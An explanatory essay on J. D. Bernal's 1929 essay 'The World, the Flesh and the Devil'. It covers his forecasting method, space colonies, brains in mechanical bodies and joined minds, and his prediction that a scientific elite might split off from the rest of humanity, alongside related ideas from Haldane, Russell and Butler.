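# J. D. Bernal's 1929 vision of humans merging with and surpassed by machines

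## Bernal, his 1929 essay and his method of prediction

*The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) is a short essay on the far future by J. D. Bernal, an Irish-born physicist who was 27 when it came out. Bernal predicted that people would build colonies in space, that surgeons would keep human brains alive inside mechanical bodies, and that electrical links would join several such brains into a single mind. He also thought humanity might split into two kinds, one that changed itself in these ways and one that did not. All the successors to humanity he describes grow out of human brains, and the essay contains no machine that thinks independently of them.

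Bernal (1901–1971) came from Nenagh in County Tipperary and won a mathematics scholarship to Emmanuel College, Cambridge. There he took up crystallography, the study of how atoms fit together in solids. The novelist C. P. Snow, a friend, writes in *Bernal, John Desmond* that Bernal neglected his final physics course to derive the 230 space groups, the complete set of symmetries a crystal can have. The work earned him a research post at the Royal Institution in London in 1923. His task was to determine the structure of graphite. According to Physics World's *J D Bernal*, he mounted a crystal in the centre of an alarm clock so that it turned while he took X-ray photographs. He returned to Cambridge in 1927 and became professor of physics at Birkbeck College, London, in 1937. His X-ray pictures of proteins and other biological molecules helped found molecular biology.

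He was also a Marxist, a wartime adviser on the Normandy landings and a peace campaigner. According to Snow, Bernal arrived at Cambridge believing in both Catholicism and Marxism, and gave up Catholicism because he could not reconcile the two. Rose and Rose (2017), in *Red Scientist*, place the essay "before and while he was becoming a Marxist", but find the same optimism about science in it as in his writings of the 1960s. Their chapter comes from the 1999 volume of essays on Bernal edited by Brenda Swann and Francis Aprahamian. Maurice Goldsmith wrote his 1980 biography without access to Bernal's archives. Andrew Brown published a much fuller one in 2005. Turney (2006) reviewed Brown's biography in *Ubiquitous thinker with a soft spot for Stalinism* and counted the essay among Bernal's three books of lasting value. Turney also found it sadly ironic that strokes in Bernal's last years left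 him unable to speak and trapped in the body he had once imagined leaving behind.

### Haldane, Russell and the To-day and To-morrow series

The essay belonged to To-day and To-morrow, a series of 110 very short books that the London publisher Kegan Paul published between 1923 and 1931. Each author described the present state of a subject and projected its future, usually fifty to a hundred years ahead. Saunders (2018), in *Post-War Imagination and the Narrative of (Future) History*, calls the series an accident. C. K. Ogden, who presided over the Heretics, a Cambridge debating society, invited the biologist J. B. S. Haldane to give a paper, and liked it so much that he arranged for Kegan Paul to publish it in 1923 as *Daedalus, or Science and the Future*. It sold well, and Ogden began asking his friends for companion volumes. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a pessimistic reply, *Icarus,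 or the Future of Science*.

The prediction that made Haldane notorious was "ectogenesis", the growth of babies in artificial wombs. Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* explains that he named his book after Daedalus not for the famous wings but for the artificial cow that Daedalus built in the myth, which led to the birth of the Minotaur, half man and half bull. Early in *Daedalus* (1923), Haldane set out part of the case against science, including the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's fear that machines would take over one of man's activities after another and "end by ousting him from the mastery of this planet". Bernal knew *Daedalus*, the first volume of the series, but did not take up its idea of machines displacing humanity.

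Bernal's account of a future life begins in an "ectogenetic factory" with artificial wombs, which he credits Haldane with having predicted convincingly. But he disagreed with Haldane about how to change the species. Bernal thought it could be done by altering either the germ plasm (the hereditary material) or the living body. Work on the germ plasm, which he called Haldane's favourite, might give people as much variety as breeders had given dogs and goldfish, and perhaps even produce new species. But it would be slow, and flesh and blood would limit the result. It would also require surgery to isolate the germ plasm, so Bernal preferred to operate on the body directly. Turney judges that the essay goes further than *Daedalus*. This choice is a large part of the reason, since an engineer who replaces organs has none of a breeder's constraints.

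Bernal took from Russell the political worry that existing rulers would use new science to keep everyone else docile. Bernal suspected that the dreams of Daedalus and the doom of Icarus might both come true.

Reviewers of the series reached most often for the word "brilliant", according to Saunders, although he illustrates this from extracts on the publisher's own dust jackets. The newspapers had more fun with Bernal. "NO MORE SEX!" announced the *Daily Herald* in February 1929, in a story that the historian Patrick McCray unearthed for *Worldly Devils*; another of its headlines promised "MEN WITH EARS UNDER LUNGS". A more considered notice, *The Man of the Future* (1929), ran in a New Zealand paper, the *Taranaki Daily News*, that December. Its unnamed reviewer found the essay "briskly dogmatic and provocative" and got some of it wrong, taking the space colonies for converted asteroids whose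 main purpose was to leave the solar system. (Bernal meant most of them to stay in orbit around the sun.)

The reviewer's two objections were better than the summary. The first was that Bernal had failed to distinguish the brain from the personality, and that observational science gave him no means of doing so. The second was about whether Bernal, as a man, wanted the future he described. He discards God and the soul at the start, then the earth, the body and the separate mind, until consciousness itself dissolves into light: "The end is negation." Bernal admitted that he found parts of this repulsive, and could answer the difficulty only by supposing that future people would want what present people do not. The reviewer asked in what sense man is the master of his fate if nobody wants this future now.

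### How Bernal proposed to forecast

Bernal took his title, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, from medieval theology, which named these as the three enemies of the Christian soul. He called them enemies of "the rational soul" instead. The world is the unintelligent forces of nature, such as heat, cold, winds and rivers. The flesh covers plants, animals and the human body with its diseases. The devil is people's own desires and fears, their "imaginations and stupidities". The essay gives each enemy a chapter and combines the results in two more.

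Bernal first sets out his method in a chapter that distinguishes the future of desire, which is what people want, from the future of fate, or destiny, which is what will happen whatever they want. He complains that human reason "has never learnt to separate them": religions promised the desired future in another world, and modern reformers demand it in this one. A scientific forecaster must set aside any preference about the outcome. This is difficult because nobody can observe the future or experiment on it. Forecasters can only predict, and those predicting the distant future lack the quick verification that other sciences rely on.

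Bernal then warns against two errors. The first is wishful thinking, which treats the future as compensation for whatever the present lacks. The second, which he considers more insidious, is taking the present for granted and so mistaking accidents of one's own society for permanent features of the universe. He observes that people's wishes distort their predictions of the near future because they care about it. They care less about the remote future but struggle to imagine it without familiar forms, and even good prophets end their predictions at a static Utopia, although all the evidence shows change speeding up.

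Bernal recommends replacing these habits with the principle of Charles Lyell, the nineteenth-century geologist who explained ancient rocks by processes still at work. Bernal thought the present and the forces acting in it already contain the future. He draws on three kinds of knowledge to predict it: history, which supplies examples but not yet laws; the physical sciences, which describe what the future will be made of and how it will be built; and knowledge of human desires. The borrowing from Lyell is looser than it looks, because Bernal reasons about the future and has no equivalent of the rocks against which geologists could check Lyell's reasoning about the past.

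Bernal handles the complexity of the subject by sorting the world into levels, each made of smaller parts, and treating whatever happens on the level below as chance. A town's death rate depends on what it spends on sanitation, but each individual death looks accidental at the level of the town. An oxygen atom behaves the same way in a nebula, a rock or a brain. Bernal's subject is the human mind, so he assumes the rest of the universe will follow its known laws except where people interfere.

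Bernal predicts human affairs in stages, starting with the immediate future, which he infers from tendencies already visible. He then considers the uses of existing knowledge, followed by further knowledge along the same lines and its side effects. He stops there because a prediction cannot include a discovery that no one has imagined.

Even this much is too complex to predict all at once, because progress in one field keeps altering progress in the others. Bernal therefore projects one field at a time, treating the others as fixed. He does this for the world, the flesh and the devil in turn, then combines the three projections and checks that they are consistent. One development can require another, as chemical control of life requires very advanced chemical technique. It can also make another pointless. Bernal's example is synthetic food, which would have no use, and no industry, if blood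 could directly power animals.

In his chapter on the material world, Bernal forecasts synthetic foods so varied in flavour and texture that cookery will rank with the arts. In the next chapter he describes brains living on artificially oxygenated blood, with most of the body gone. He eventually concludes that the need to produce food will rapidly disappear, so the earlier chapter alone doesn't give his final view.

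### Where the method gives way

Bernal grants "a considerable chance" that some unpredictable discovery will divert the whole course of development, and replies only that being deterred by this would mean giving up prediction altogether. That is a fair defence of attempting prediction, but it gives little reason for confidence in the result. Yet in his final chapter he gives his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring". He supports the figure with arguments about causes at work in the present and offers no calculation, so it is best read as an expression of how seriously he took the scheme.

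The electronic computer shows what the exclusion can miss, though it had been partly imagined. Ego Media points out that H. Stafford Hatfield wrote in *Automaton*, published in the same series in 1928, that what remained to develop was "the mechanical brain, the link between instrument and tool". Hatfield did not foresee what form this brain would take, and Bernal gave its role to the human brain.

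He also concedes that a forecaster may know roughly where a field is going without knowing how fast. Because the fields affect one another, uncertainty about their speeds makes the combined picture less reliable the further ahead one looks. He therefore gives almost no dates, writing instead that things will happen "soon", "ultimately" or "sooner or later". This is honest, but it makes the forecasts hard to refute, because anything that hasn't happened yet could still happen later.

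Another difficulty comes from predicting changes in one field while holding the others fixed. A simple example, not from Bernal, shows why. Suppose an outcome is the product of two quantities, both now equal to 1, and each will grow to 10. Raising either one alone increases the outcome by 9, so adding the two gains to the starting value gives a forecast of 19. The true figure is 100. The discrepancy hardly matters for small changes, but Bernal's changes are enormous, and most of what is interesting about them would come from their combined effects. He knew this and wrote his later chapters to deal with it. He could check that one development did not contradict another, but he had no rule for estimating their joint effects. He also could not keep to his own restriction. When he discusses life in a space colony, he admits that unchanged human beings might find it extremely dull, and he has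 to rely on the assumption from later chapters that their interests will have changed.

The most serious problem with Bernal's method is the distinction it starts from, between the future of desire and the future of fate. He tells the forecaster to set desire aside, but adds that human desires are "already tending to be the chief agent of change in the universe". If so, the future of fate depends on the future of desire, and nobody can work out the first while ignoring the second. Bernal can partly answer this objection. A forecaster's own hopes are a source of bias, but other people's hopes are facts about the world, and he can study them while distrusting his own. Bernal also notes that people rarely get the change they wanted, which leaves destiny partly independent of desire. But this answer works only for a forecaster who has no influence on events. By the last page Bernal is describing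 the future as "a function of our own action", and publishing a vivid picture of what people might become affects, at least slightly, whether they try to become it. The *Taranaki Daily News* reviewer therefore had good reason to ask what Bernal himself wanted, even though the book claimed to leave wants out.

### Bernal's own review, 1968

Bernal wrote a foreword, dated November 1968, for a new edition of the essay that Jonathan Cape published in 1970. He said that it was his first book, that he was still greatly attached to it, and that he thought it held the seeds of many ideas he had worked on since. He also pointed out that he had written it before the discovery of nuclear fission, and so before atomic power and the atom bomb.

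Bernal judged his physical predictions generously, with some justification. Energy supplies had grown far beyond his forecast, and rockets had made space travel a fact. He listed the laser and the electronic computer as two further triumphs of physics, but said of the computer only that all guidance and communications systems now used it. He did not connect it with thinking, or with the brains in mechanical bodies that he had described forty years before. He considered the double helix structure of DNA the greatest discovery in modern science. This discovery put the hereditary material, which he had passed over in 1929 as inaccessible and slow to work with, at the centre of biology.

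Bernal was more critical of the other chapters. The chapter on the devil "remains the most important", he wrote, but he had relied too much on the language of Freud, which newer ideas were likely to replace; memory, for instance, now seemed to have a chemical basis. He thought the closing chapters, which combined his separate projections, needed the most alteration and "real predictive power". He could not say where a revision would lead, but he hoped that research on animal behaviour would help to deduce the future of mankind from its origins, again applying Lyell's geological principle, this time to instincts.

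## From space colonies to mechanized bodies and joined minds

Bernal's case for leaving the earth starts from sunlight. He argued that people on earth, however efficient they became, could never use more than about one two-billionth of the energy the sun gives out. People living in space could collect some of the rest. The fraction is easy to check. Seen from the sun, the earth is a disc of area πR², where R is about 3,959 miles. At the earth's distance d, about 93 million miles, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The earth therefore catches R²/4d² of the sunlight, or about one part in 2.2 billion.

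### The globe

Bernal imagined space colonists living in a hollow sphere about ten miles across, in orbit around the sun. The builders would attach an asteroid about a hundred yards wide to a space vessel, hollow it out and use the removed material to build a first protective shell. They would then use material from other asteroids, moons or the rings of Saturn to rework the shell bit by bit, making it wider and thinner.

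He compared the finished globe to "an enormously complicated single-celled plant", because all its nourishment would enter through its skin as light. The skin would be hard, thin and transparent. Under it, either a fluid resembling chlorophyll would turn carbon dioxide into carbohydrates, or electrical equipment would absorb the light directly. With electrical equipment, the globe would probably also need vast thin wings to catch more light. The next layer would be stores of solid oxygen, ice and carbon compounds, perhaps a quarter of a mile thick. The machinery inside that layer would control the air, make food and recycle all the waste. Twenty or thirty thousand people would live in the weightless space at the centre, flying about on short wings, with a few soundproof cells for work that needed quiet. Bernal thought they would need no more government than the guests of a hotel.

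He also claimed that an interior eight miles across would hold as much usable space as a countryside 150 miles square, allowing fifty feet of air above the ground. The sphere's volume would be about 268 cubic miles and the countryside's about 213, so the sphere would hold even more than he claimed. With 25,000 inhabitants, the equivalent countryside would have about one person per square mile.

Bernal's engineering is weaker than his geometry. He wrote that without gravity the construction "would not be an engineering feat of any magnitude". That is fair with regard to weight, but the shell also has to contain the air. At ordinary pressure, a structural steel wall around an eight-mile interior would have to be more than a metre thick, and the air alone would weigh about 1.3 billion tonnes, roughly a thousand times as much as the asteroid the builders started with. Bernal relied on new molecular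 materials far better than steel. He doesn't explain how the oxygen would stay solid, which requires about −219 °C, between a sunlit skin and a warm interior.

Bernal wanted the globe to grow and reproduce as well as keep its inhabitants alive. He thought the most likely method was to build a new globe against the outside of the old one until the new one could function on its own. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, describes the globe as self-maintaining and self-reproducing, much like a living organism. Bernal expected the globes to develop in different directions and compete for sunlight and meteoric matter, until some colony left for another star.

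The globe may be only temporary, however, since most of its bulk exists to supply air, food and warmth to ordinary bodies. In a later chapter combining his forecasts, Bernal concluded that people who had got rid of most of the body would no longer need such an enclosure. They would have the same advantage over globe-dwellers that a mobile animal cell has over a plant cell in its rigid wall.

### The mechanized human

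Bernal's argument for replacing the body begins with a history of tools. When an ape-ancestor first picked up a stone, it temporarily added a foreign object to its body. Clothes made such additions permanent, and spectacles extended them to the sense organs. Almost all of these additions stay outside the skin, and he thought the decisive step would come when people put foreign objects into living tissue.

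Bernal also argued that limbs waste energy. An animal uses its limbs to get food and its organs to turn the food into blood, but a civilized worker lives increasingly by thinking. For such a person, he wrote, "the limbs are mere parasites", taking nine-tenths of the energy in food and needing exercise as well. That figure is too high, because a resting adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and the liver, heart and kidneys use much of the rest. The argument also assumes that the body exists to support thinking, which Bernal needed to prove.

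Bernal asked readers to take the rest of his account "rather as a fable". It begins with an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck, or whose cells wear out, and who must give up his body or die. Once surgeons had saved a few such people and found their existence tolerable, the operation might become the normal end of an ordinary life.

That life would begin with what Bernal called the larval stage, lasting between sixty and 120 years, which he suggested filling with dancing, poetry and love-making. A "chrysalis" stage would follow, "complicated and rather unpleasant", in which surgeons would rebuild the existing organs and attach new ones. The patient would have to learn what the new senses meant and how to work the new limbs. Spare nerve connections would allow further changes. The surgeons themselves would soon be transformed people, operating through machines.

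Bernal's mechanized body would probably be a short cylinder of rigid fibrous material. Inside it, the brain would float in fluid at a steady temperature, while an artificial heart, lung and digestive system outside supplied it with fresh blood. The eyes and ears would stay attached to the brain, and the eyes would look into an optical box that could switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. Smell and taste would become instruments for chemical testing. The arms, like a crustacean's, would share one general plan but range from micro-manipulators to heavy levers. Another set of organs would repair the blood supply.

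Other sense organs and limbs would be separate from the cylinder, some of them far away. Several people could take turns using them, so a remote eye or hand would belong to whoever was operating it. A brain with this equipment would rarely have to travel, and Bernal thought most would stay in one place for safety.

Bernal saw the obvious objection that people could operate all this machinery from outside and keep their bodies intact. He granted that the first mechanized humans might perform worse than healthy people, but replied that they would still be better off than the dead. He also thought the body's limits would eventually hold everyone else back. The first reply is a good one for the physiologist with the broken neck, but it gives a healthy sixty-year-old much less reason to have the operation, which Bernal wanted to become routine.

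The science writer Philip Ball, in Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild*, traces the cylinder to the science fiction of the period. Two years before Bernal's essay, the magazine *Amazing Stories* published Francis Flagg's "The Machine Man of Ardathia", in which the visitor from the future is a fetus-like human in a glass case, wired to machinery. The close resemblance doesn't show that Bernal had read the story, but he certainly had a laboratory experiment in mind.

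### The dog experiment and the present evidence

As evidence that a brain could live without its body, Bernal wrote that the experiment "has already been performed on a dog", which he considered three-quarters of the way to performing it on a human. He named no experimenter, but he was probably referring to Sergei Brukhonenko and Sergei Chechulin, who kept the severed heads of dogs alive in Moscow. According to Salon's *Russians who raised the dead* (2013), Brukhonenko demonstrated his machine, the autojektor, in May 1925. Two electric pumps drew blood from the head into a glass chamber, where it was warmed and took up oxygen, then returned it to the head. The head survived for about a hundred minutes before the blood clotted.

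In 1926 Brukhonenko stopped a whole dog's heart and maintained its circulation for two hours, according to *Evolution of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*. The circuit used a separate pair of ventilated lungs to supply oxygen, so it was partly alive, as Bernal thought his own blood-supply system might be. The work was accessible in western Europe because the Moscow group also published in French-language journals from 1928–1929, according to *Between Air and Artery*, a history of heart-lung machines. By February 1929 a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reported that a head had lived for three and a half hours. When the playwright George Bernard Shaw, whom Bernal mentions in the essay, heard of the machine, he joked that he was tempted to have his own head cut off so he could keep dictating plays without having to dress or eat, according to Salon.

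A severed head falls short of Bernal's cylinder because the brain stays in its skull with its senses attached. Progress since then has been slow. Researchers have kept the isolated brains of many kinds of animal alive for hours, and sometimes days, but Bernal wanted at least three hundred years. As of 2026, nobody has achieved a lasting head transplant, which poses many of the same problems.

Bernal wrote that a brain kept alive but permanently cut off from the world would be as good as dead, so surgeons would also have to attach its nerves to apparatus that could send and receive nerve messages. Physiologists already knew that nerve impulses were electrical, and he regarded the rest as a matter of delicate surgery.

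### Compound minds

Bernal reasoned that if surgeons could connect a nerve to an electrical device, they could also connect it to another person's brain, by wire or radio. People would first use such links to exchange thoughts while working together. The links would later become permanent, and several brains would come to function as one organism, a compound mind.

Bernal thought joining minds would change death. A single mechanized human would still die after three hundred or perhaps a thousand years. But a compound mind could replace its members one at a time, and each would pass nearly all its memories and feelings to the common stock before dying. Barring catastrophe, the group would be immortal. That does not mean the dying member would survive, just as grandparents do not survive because their family remembers them. Bernal answered that members would feel more completely part of the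 whole than any religious fanatic does. This might make death easier to accept, but it would not prevent it.

Members would soon specialize, some handling the senses and others keeping the rest in working order. Bernal called the resulting hierarchy a complex mind. It could perceive geological change as movement and tell apart the fastest vibrations of matter.

Bernal gives two accounts of how much individuality would remain once minds were joined. In the chapter on the flesh, he says that each brain would keep "a certain individuality", because its cells would be more densely connected to one another than to other brains, and that individual identity would not be lost. Two chapters later he writes that "the very existence of the ego would be impaired for the first time" and that the partial and corporate personalities would have to find some equilibrium. The second account is more believable.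 If memories and feelings are common property, denser connections within a brain aren't enough to make some of them belong to one individual.

Bernal left open whether the complexes would merge into one intelligence or multiply and come into conflict, though he thought distance made the second more likely. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the sun to the earth, so the parts of a mind spread over the solar system could not share thoughts quickly.

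### Replacing the brain

The last step removes the brain itself. Bernal expected people to make living matter and then improve on it, using a thousand materials instead of nature's one. This matter would gradually take over memory, reflexes and other functions he considered inferior. The brain would spread out into separate groups of cells, making every part accessible for repair. He wrote that even replacing a brain cell with "a synthetic apparatus" "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness".

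Bernal thought life would eventually take a new form that "conserves none of the substance and all the spirit of the old". He could imagine humanity later becoming masses of atoms that communicate by radiation, and perhaps finally becoming light.

The case for survival is that no single replacement seems large enough to end a person. People already lose brain cells and remain the same person, and if a synthetic cell does exactly what the old one did, the person should notice nothing. But many harmless steps can add up to a large change, as they do when a child grows into an adult. The argument also works only if the synthetic cell reproduces whatever in the original matters to consciousness. Ball notes that neuroscientists still dispute whether the brain is purely an information processor whose work a computer could do equally well.

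A further difficulty is that the replacement parts could be copied. If engineers made two of each and assembled a second brain from the spares, both brains would have the same memories and an equal claim to be the original person, but they would be two people. Continuity of memory and function therefore cannot be quite the same thing as being one particular person.

Bernal's plan makes it even harder for a person to survive the process, because he wanted better parts rather than equivalent ones. A mind with new senses, a new sense of time and engineered memory would grow less like the original even if its existence were never interrupted. He seems to have accepted this for the species. He wrote that the heritage of mankind would dwindle until it survived "perhaps as some curious relic", and compared the change to the first appearance of life on earth. A person might survive the early stages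 of gradual replacement, but the mind that existed by the end would be better described as a successor.

### Machines as organs

Machines have no desires of their own at any stage of this sequence. They serve as limbs, eyes, pumps and surgical instruments, and Bernal called the remote ones "angels" because they would carry a mind's attention to places no living body could go. He expected artificial life to serve people in the same way, as an aid that they would not allow "to evolve freely except for experimental purposes".

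Samuel Butler had imagined the opposite in 1863. In "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, he proposed that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. Humans would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". Machines would treat humans well because they would need them for maintenance and reproduction. Butler ended the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine.

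Two years later, Butler answered his own argument in "Lucubratio Ebria", reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). He called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures with a future of their own. He described them instead as "extra-corporaneous limbs", and wrote that a well-developed specimen of humanity had an umbrella, a watch, spectacles and perhaps false teeth. This is very nearly Bernal's argument about the stone and the spectacles, and *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* also places Bernal closer to this essay than to Butler's earlier one.

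S. Fowler Wright took up the first Butler's theme in "Automata", published in *Weird Tales* in September 1929, the same year as Bernal's essay. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wright, S Fowler* describes it as three parables about machines taking over human prerogatives. Wright's machines learn to reproduce and then to design their own offspring, and humanity dies out, which only "a war sufficiently disastrous to destroy the world's machinery" could have prevented.

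Bernal gave no reason why his rule against free evolution would hold. His globes already come close to breaking it, since they reproduce, diverge and compete for resources, though with people inside them. The artificial matter that people first use as a tool also ends up replacing the brain that directed it. Butler and Wright feared that machines would defeat humanity from outside, but Bernal's scheme involves no contest because the tools and their users gradually merge.

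### What the body does for the mind

The scheme also depends on the mind surviving the loss of the body. Rose and Rose connect the essay's "disembodied intelligences" with Bernal's archive, which preserves his science and politics but leaves out his sexual life. Their observation is about Bernal's biography rather than the nature of mind, and "disembodied" is too strong, since his imagined creatures have telescopes and a dozen arms. But it does fit the essay, in which Bernal kept the parts of the body that inspect and manipulate things and gave much less thought to the parts involved in hunger, fear and attraction.

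Bernal described the brain as living on "correctly prescribed blood", but blood carries hormones from glands throughout the body, and these affect mood, sleep and desire. Whoever chose the prescription would therefore be choosing part of the patient's character.

Bernal himself stated the objection best. He wrote that the human mind has always evolved with a body, and that the connections between them must exceed our imagination. Even perfectly sound surgery would have far-reaching mental effects that nobody could predict. They might "wreck the whole organism", or greatly increase its mental grasp. He expected the sexual instincts to survive in some unrecognizable form, with part of their energy going into research and much more into art. He also expected people to go ahead with the surgery without considering the psychological consequences, because they had always ignored the side effects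 of getting what they wanted.

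## Human desire, the division of humanity and rule by scientists

Bernal thought his space colonies and mechanical bodies seemed fanciful for a psychological reason, since people would build them only if they wanted them and could think well enough to carry them out. He considered human desires and confusions, which he called the devil, harder to overcome than gravity or disease. The devil was hard even to study, because "he is inside ourselves, we cannot see him", and Bernal judged that the psychology of 1929 had got little further than physics in the time of Aristotle. He therefore tried only to estimate how far people's own minds might slow or stop the changes he had predicted. He argued that progress would end if people lost either the capacity for creative thought or the desire to use it. In 1968 he still considered this the most important chapter.

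### The capacity to think and the desire to

Specialization was the most visible threat to creative thought. As knowledge grows, each scientist knows less about neighbouring fields. Bernal compared the result to an army that has advanced so fast that its communications have broken down. He proposed sorting and summarizing knowledge so that every researcher could easily absorb what he needed from other fields.

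He also expected scientists to work differently. He compared the scientist of his day to "a primitive savage" who hunted alone or in a small party and owed much of his success to plentiful game. Just as hunters had to take up farming when game ran out, scientists would have to take up planned projects that employed hundreds of people for years. Bernal admitted that researchers might lose their independence and originality. He hoped that better education would allow even routine workers to alter the course of a project, and that organizers could turn "the incoherent ideas of the thinkers" into plans. A decade later he was campaigning for research of this kind.

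Nature might also prove too complicated for the number of able minds available. Bernal replied that, judging from experience, nature is never as complicated as it looks. But that experience is a biased sample, since it consists largely of problems that scientists managed to solve.

Bernal was more worried about human desire. He thought every culture depended on a few abnormal people of unusual ability and a mass of people who held to tradition. The mass, or really its ruling class, decided which abilities counted, so someone who became a physicist in 1929 would have become a theologian in the Middle Ages. Following Freud, he also thought science and art might be outlets for unsatisfied primitive desires. If so, and if psychologists taught people to satisfy those desires directly, people might have no energy left for science. Humanity might settle permanently into a life of eating, drinking,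 friendship, love-making, dancing and singing.

Bernal preferred to believe that people free of inner conflict could have both pleasure and intellectual work. He borrowed Freud's division of the mind into the id (primitive wishes), the ego (its contact with reality) and the super-ego (its ideals), and hoped that psychologists would bring the ideals into line with reality while making the id useful and harmless. He thought mechanical and biological progress would then be "almost necessary", because a healthy intellectual humanity would tire of metaphysics and want to transform the universe. Bernal offered no evidence that healthy people would want this. If science is a compensation for unhappiness, happier people might do less of it.

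Even people who wanted progress would have to overcome their disgust at its methods. Bernal said he had felt this distaste himself when imagining the bodily changes, and that most people would feel it far more strongly about even the milder ones. He thought rapid change made people's emotional reactions more violent but also gave more power to the groups causing it, and that the outcome depended on which effect grew faster. So far the power had grown faster, and "the mechanists have always been the victors". A crisis could reverse this, and he thought it more likely to come from society's failure to adjust to machines than from technical weakness. He cited recent books by Aldous Huxley and D. H. Lawrence as signs of a turn against mechanization, which might be closer than people supposed.

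### Two kinds of human being

The struggle could end in victory for the mechanizers or for their opponents, whom Bernal called the humanizers. Otherwise the human race might divide, with one part developing "a fully-balanced humanity" and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". He called this dimorphism, the biological term for the existence of two distinct forms within a species.

Haldane had already imagined such a division in "The Last Judgment" (1927), much of which takes the form of a broadcast to infants on Venus some forty million years from now. The people of earth live for three thousand years, have almost abolished pain, and devote themselves to art and personal relationships. They also take their power from the tides, which slows the earth's rotation and eventually brings the moon back towards them. They do nothing effective about it, because most of them view the death of the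 species "with less aversion than their own". A few hundred thousand people try to save the species by breeding their descendants, over more than ten thousand years, to survive the heat and thin oxygen of Venus. Eleven of their 1,734 projectiles land satisfactorily. The colonists become a super-organism whose members hear the voice of the community at every moment and no longer feel pity. When the last crew to arrive cannot have fertile children with them, the colonists use the crew for experiments. The moon then breaks up and destroys everyone on earth.

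According to Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), a study of transhumanist political thought, this division of the species influenced Bernal. Haldane's colonists become a separate species through selective breeding to escape a catastrophe, whereas Bernal's would begin as a social class and complete the separation through surgery.

In Bernal's account, primates developed intelligence to satisfy their desires in a difficult world. He thought industry was close to meeting everybody's basic needs, after which people might "live to think instead of thinking to live". But he noted that evolution rarely transforms a whole population, and that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. He conceded that the analogy with humanity was imperfect, because humanity now formed virtually a single society and there was no precedent for a new type emerging from the middle of one.

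Bernal thought earlier aristocracies had never become permanently separate because they differed only superficially from other people and did not keep moving ahead, which let others overthrow them or catch up. Scientists, he thought, might be different. As governments came to depend on expert advice, real power would pass to advisory bodies, and once some of the experts began altering their bodies there would be "an effective bar" between them and everyone else. Without giving a basis for the figure, Bernal put this class at perhaps ten per cent of the world's population, or about 200 million people in 1929. He thought separation would cause less conflict than trying to transform everybody, and that a peaceful and prosperous majority might leave these "fanatical but useful people" alone until it was too late to stop them.

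Bernal also gave reasons why humanity might stay together. Scientists had never formed a hereditary caste. They relied on growing numbers of routine workers, and they needed first-class minds, which could turn up anywhere. Until someone could recognize a future genius in an infant or an ovum, or produce one by training, science would have to educate and recruit from the whole population. He thought the strongest obstacle to a split was probably the scientists' own feelings. Outside their work they were like other people, and they would be shocked to hear they were founding a new species. They felt they were serving humanity, whether they invented submarines or depth charges.

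Bernal expected these obstacles to weaken with time. Scientific corporations would control large funds and might become almost independent states, running experiments that outsiders could no longer judge. A capitalist state would probably not tolerate this, so he thought the world would first have to pass through a dictatorship of the proletariat. In a secure Soviet state, scientific institutions "would in fact gradually become the government". Scientists would become more loyal to science than to a class, a nation or the rest of humanity. Everyone else would be taught to put scientific values above moral and political ones, which would make them less likely to resist.

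That last step works against his conclusion, because an education that taught everyone to value science would also prepare more people to become scientists, and a class that keeps admitting newcomers is unlikely to become a separate species. The bodily barrier is the stronger part of the argument, but it divides humanity only if surgery is scarce or most people refuse it. In his chapter on the flesh, Bernal had suggested that people might normally have the operation at the end of an ordinary life, which would leave no lasting division.

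### What would happen to the unaltered

Bernal expected scientific rulers to keep the majority happy at first. Psychologists and physiologists would discover how to direct the masses into "harmless occupations" and maintain "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". People would enjoy their bodies, arts and religions, and leave others to run the world.

Bernal thought that if both kinds of human being remained on earth, there might not be room for them. The transformed would then "be obliged in self-defence to reduce the numbers of the others" until the others no longer seriously inconvenienced them. He called this self-defence but described no attack, only a lack of room. He did not specify whether the transformed would reduce the others' numbers by killing people or by preventing births.

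Bernal thought space colonies offered "a very convenient solution". The transformed could leave, and the old mankind would keep the earth, which might become "a human zoo", so intelligently managed that its inhabitants would not know they were there for observation and experiment. Bell and Taillandier interpret space colonization as Bernal's way of avoiding the domination or genocide of unmodified people. It could avoid genocide, but secretly keeping people for experiments is domination, however pleasant their conditions.

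### Forecast or recommendation

Bernal wrote, perhaps jokingly, that the prospect "should please both sides", since the scientists would get more knowledge and the humanists a good life on earth. He immediately added that it somehow fails to satisfy, because people do not really want the probable future and still hope for a supernatural one.

There is good evidence that Bernal meant only to forecast. He gave about an even chance to the whole scheme "or something like it", not to the zoo or the reduction in numbers separately. He described the forces against division as well as those for it, and said that any fear of immediate dimorphism was unfounded. On the conflict between mechanizers and humanizers, he wrote that people could only act on their own wishes and that anyone's opponent "may be as right as himself", which few advocates would concede.

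His vocabulary is less neutral. He described the division as between "a progressive and an unprogressive part", and wrote that from one point of view "the humanity that counts" would change together, leaving behind "those too stupid or too stubborn to change". His closing question is also loaded, because it makes refusal sound immature. He asked whether people would turn away from a future that offends their earliest desires, or whether recognizing their new powers would be enough to make them want the future they "will have to bring about".

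Bernal probably wanted some people to transform themselves and was forecasting what might happen to everyone else, without recommending it or objecting to it. Haldane made his own position clearer. In his epilogue to "The Last Judgment", he called the society on Venus a "monstrous ant-heap" and said that his ideal lay somewhere between it and the pleasure-seeking earth. Bernal's tolerance towards opponents would mean little once humanity had divided, because people who do not know they are in a zoo cannot decide whether to stay in it.

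### Russell's objection and Bernal's reply

In his reply to Haldane's *Daedalus*, Bertrand Russell had warned that science makes those in power better able to achieve their purposes, whether good or evil. He expected physiologists to learn to control emotion, perhaps through the glands. A state could then give the children of its rulers a disposition to command and the children of workers a disposition to obey, and socialist oratory could not change this.

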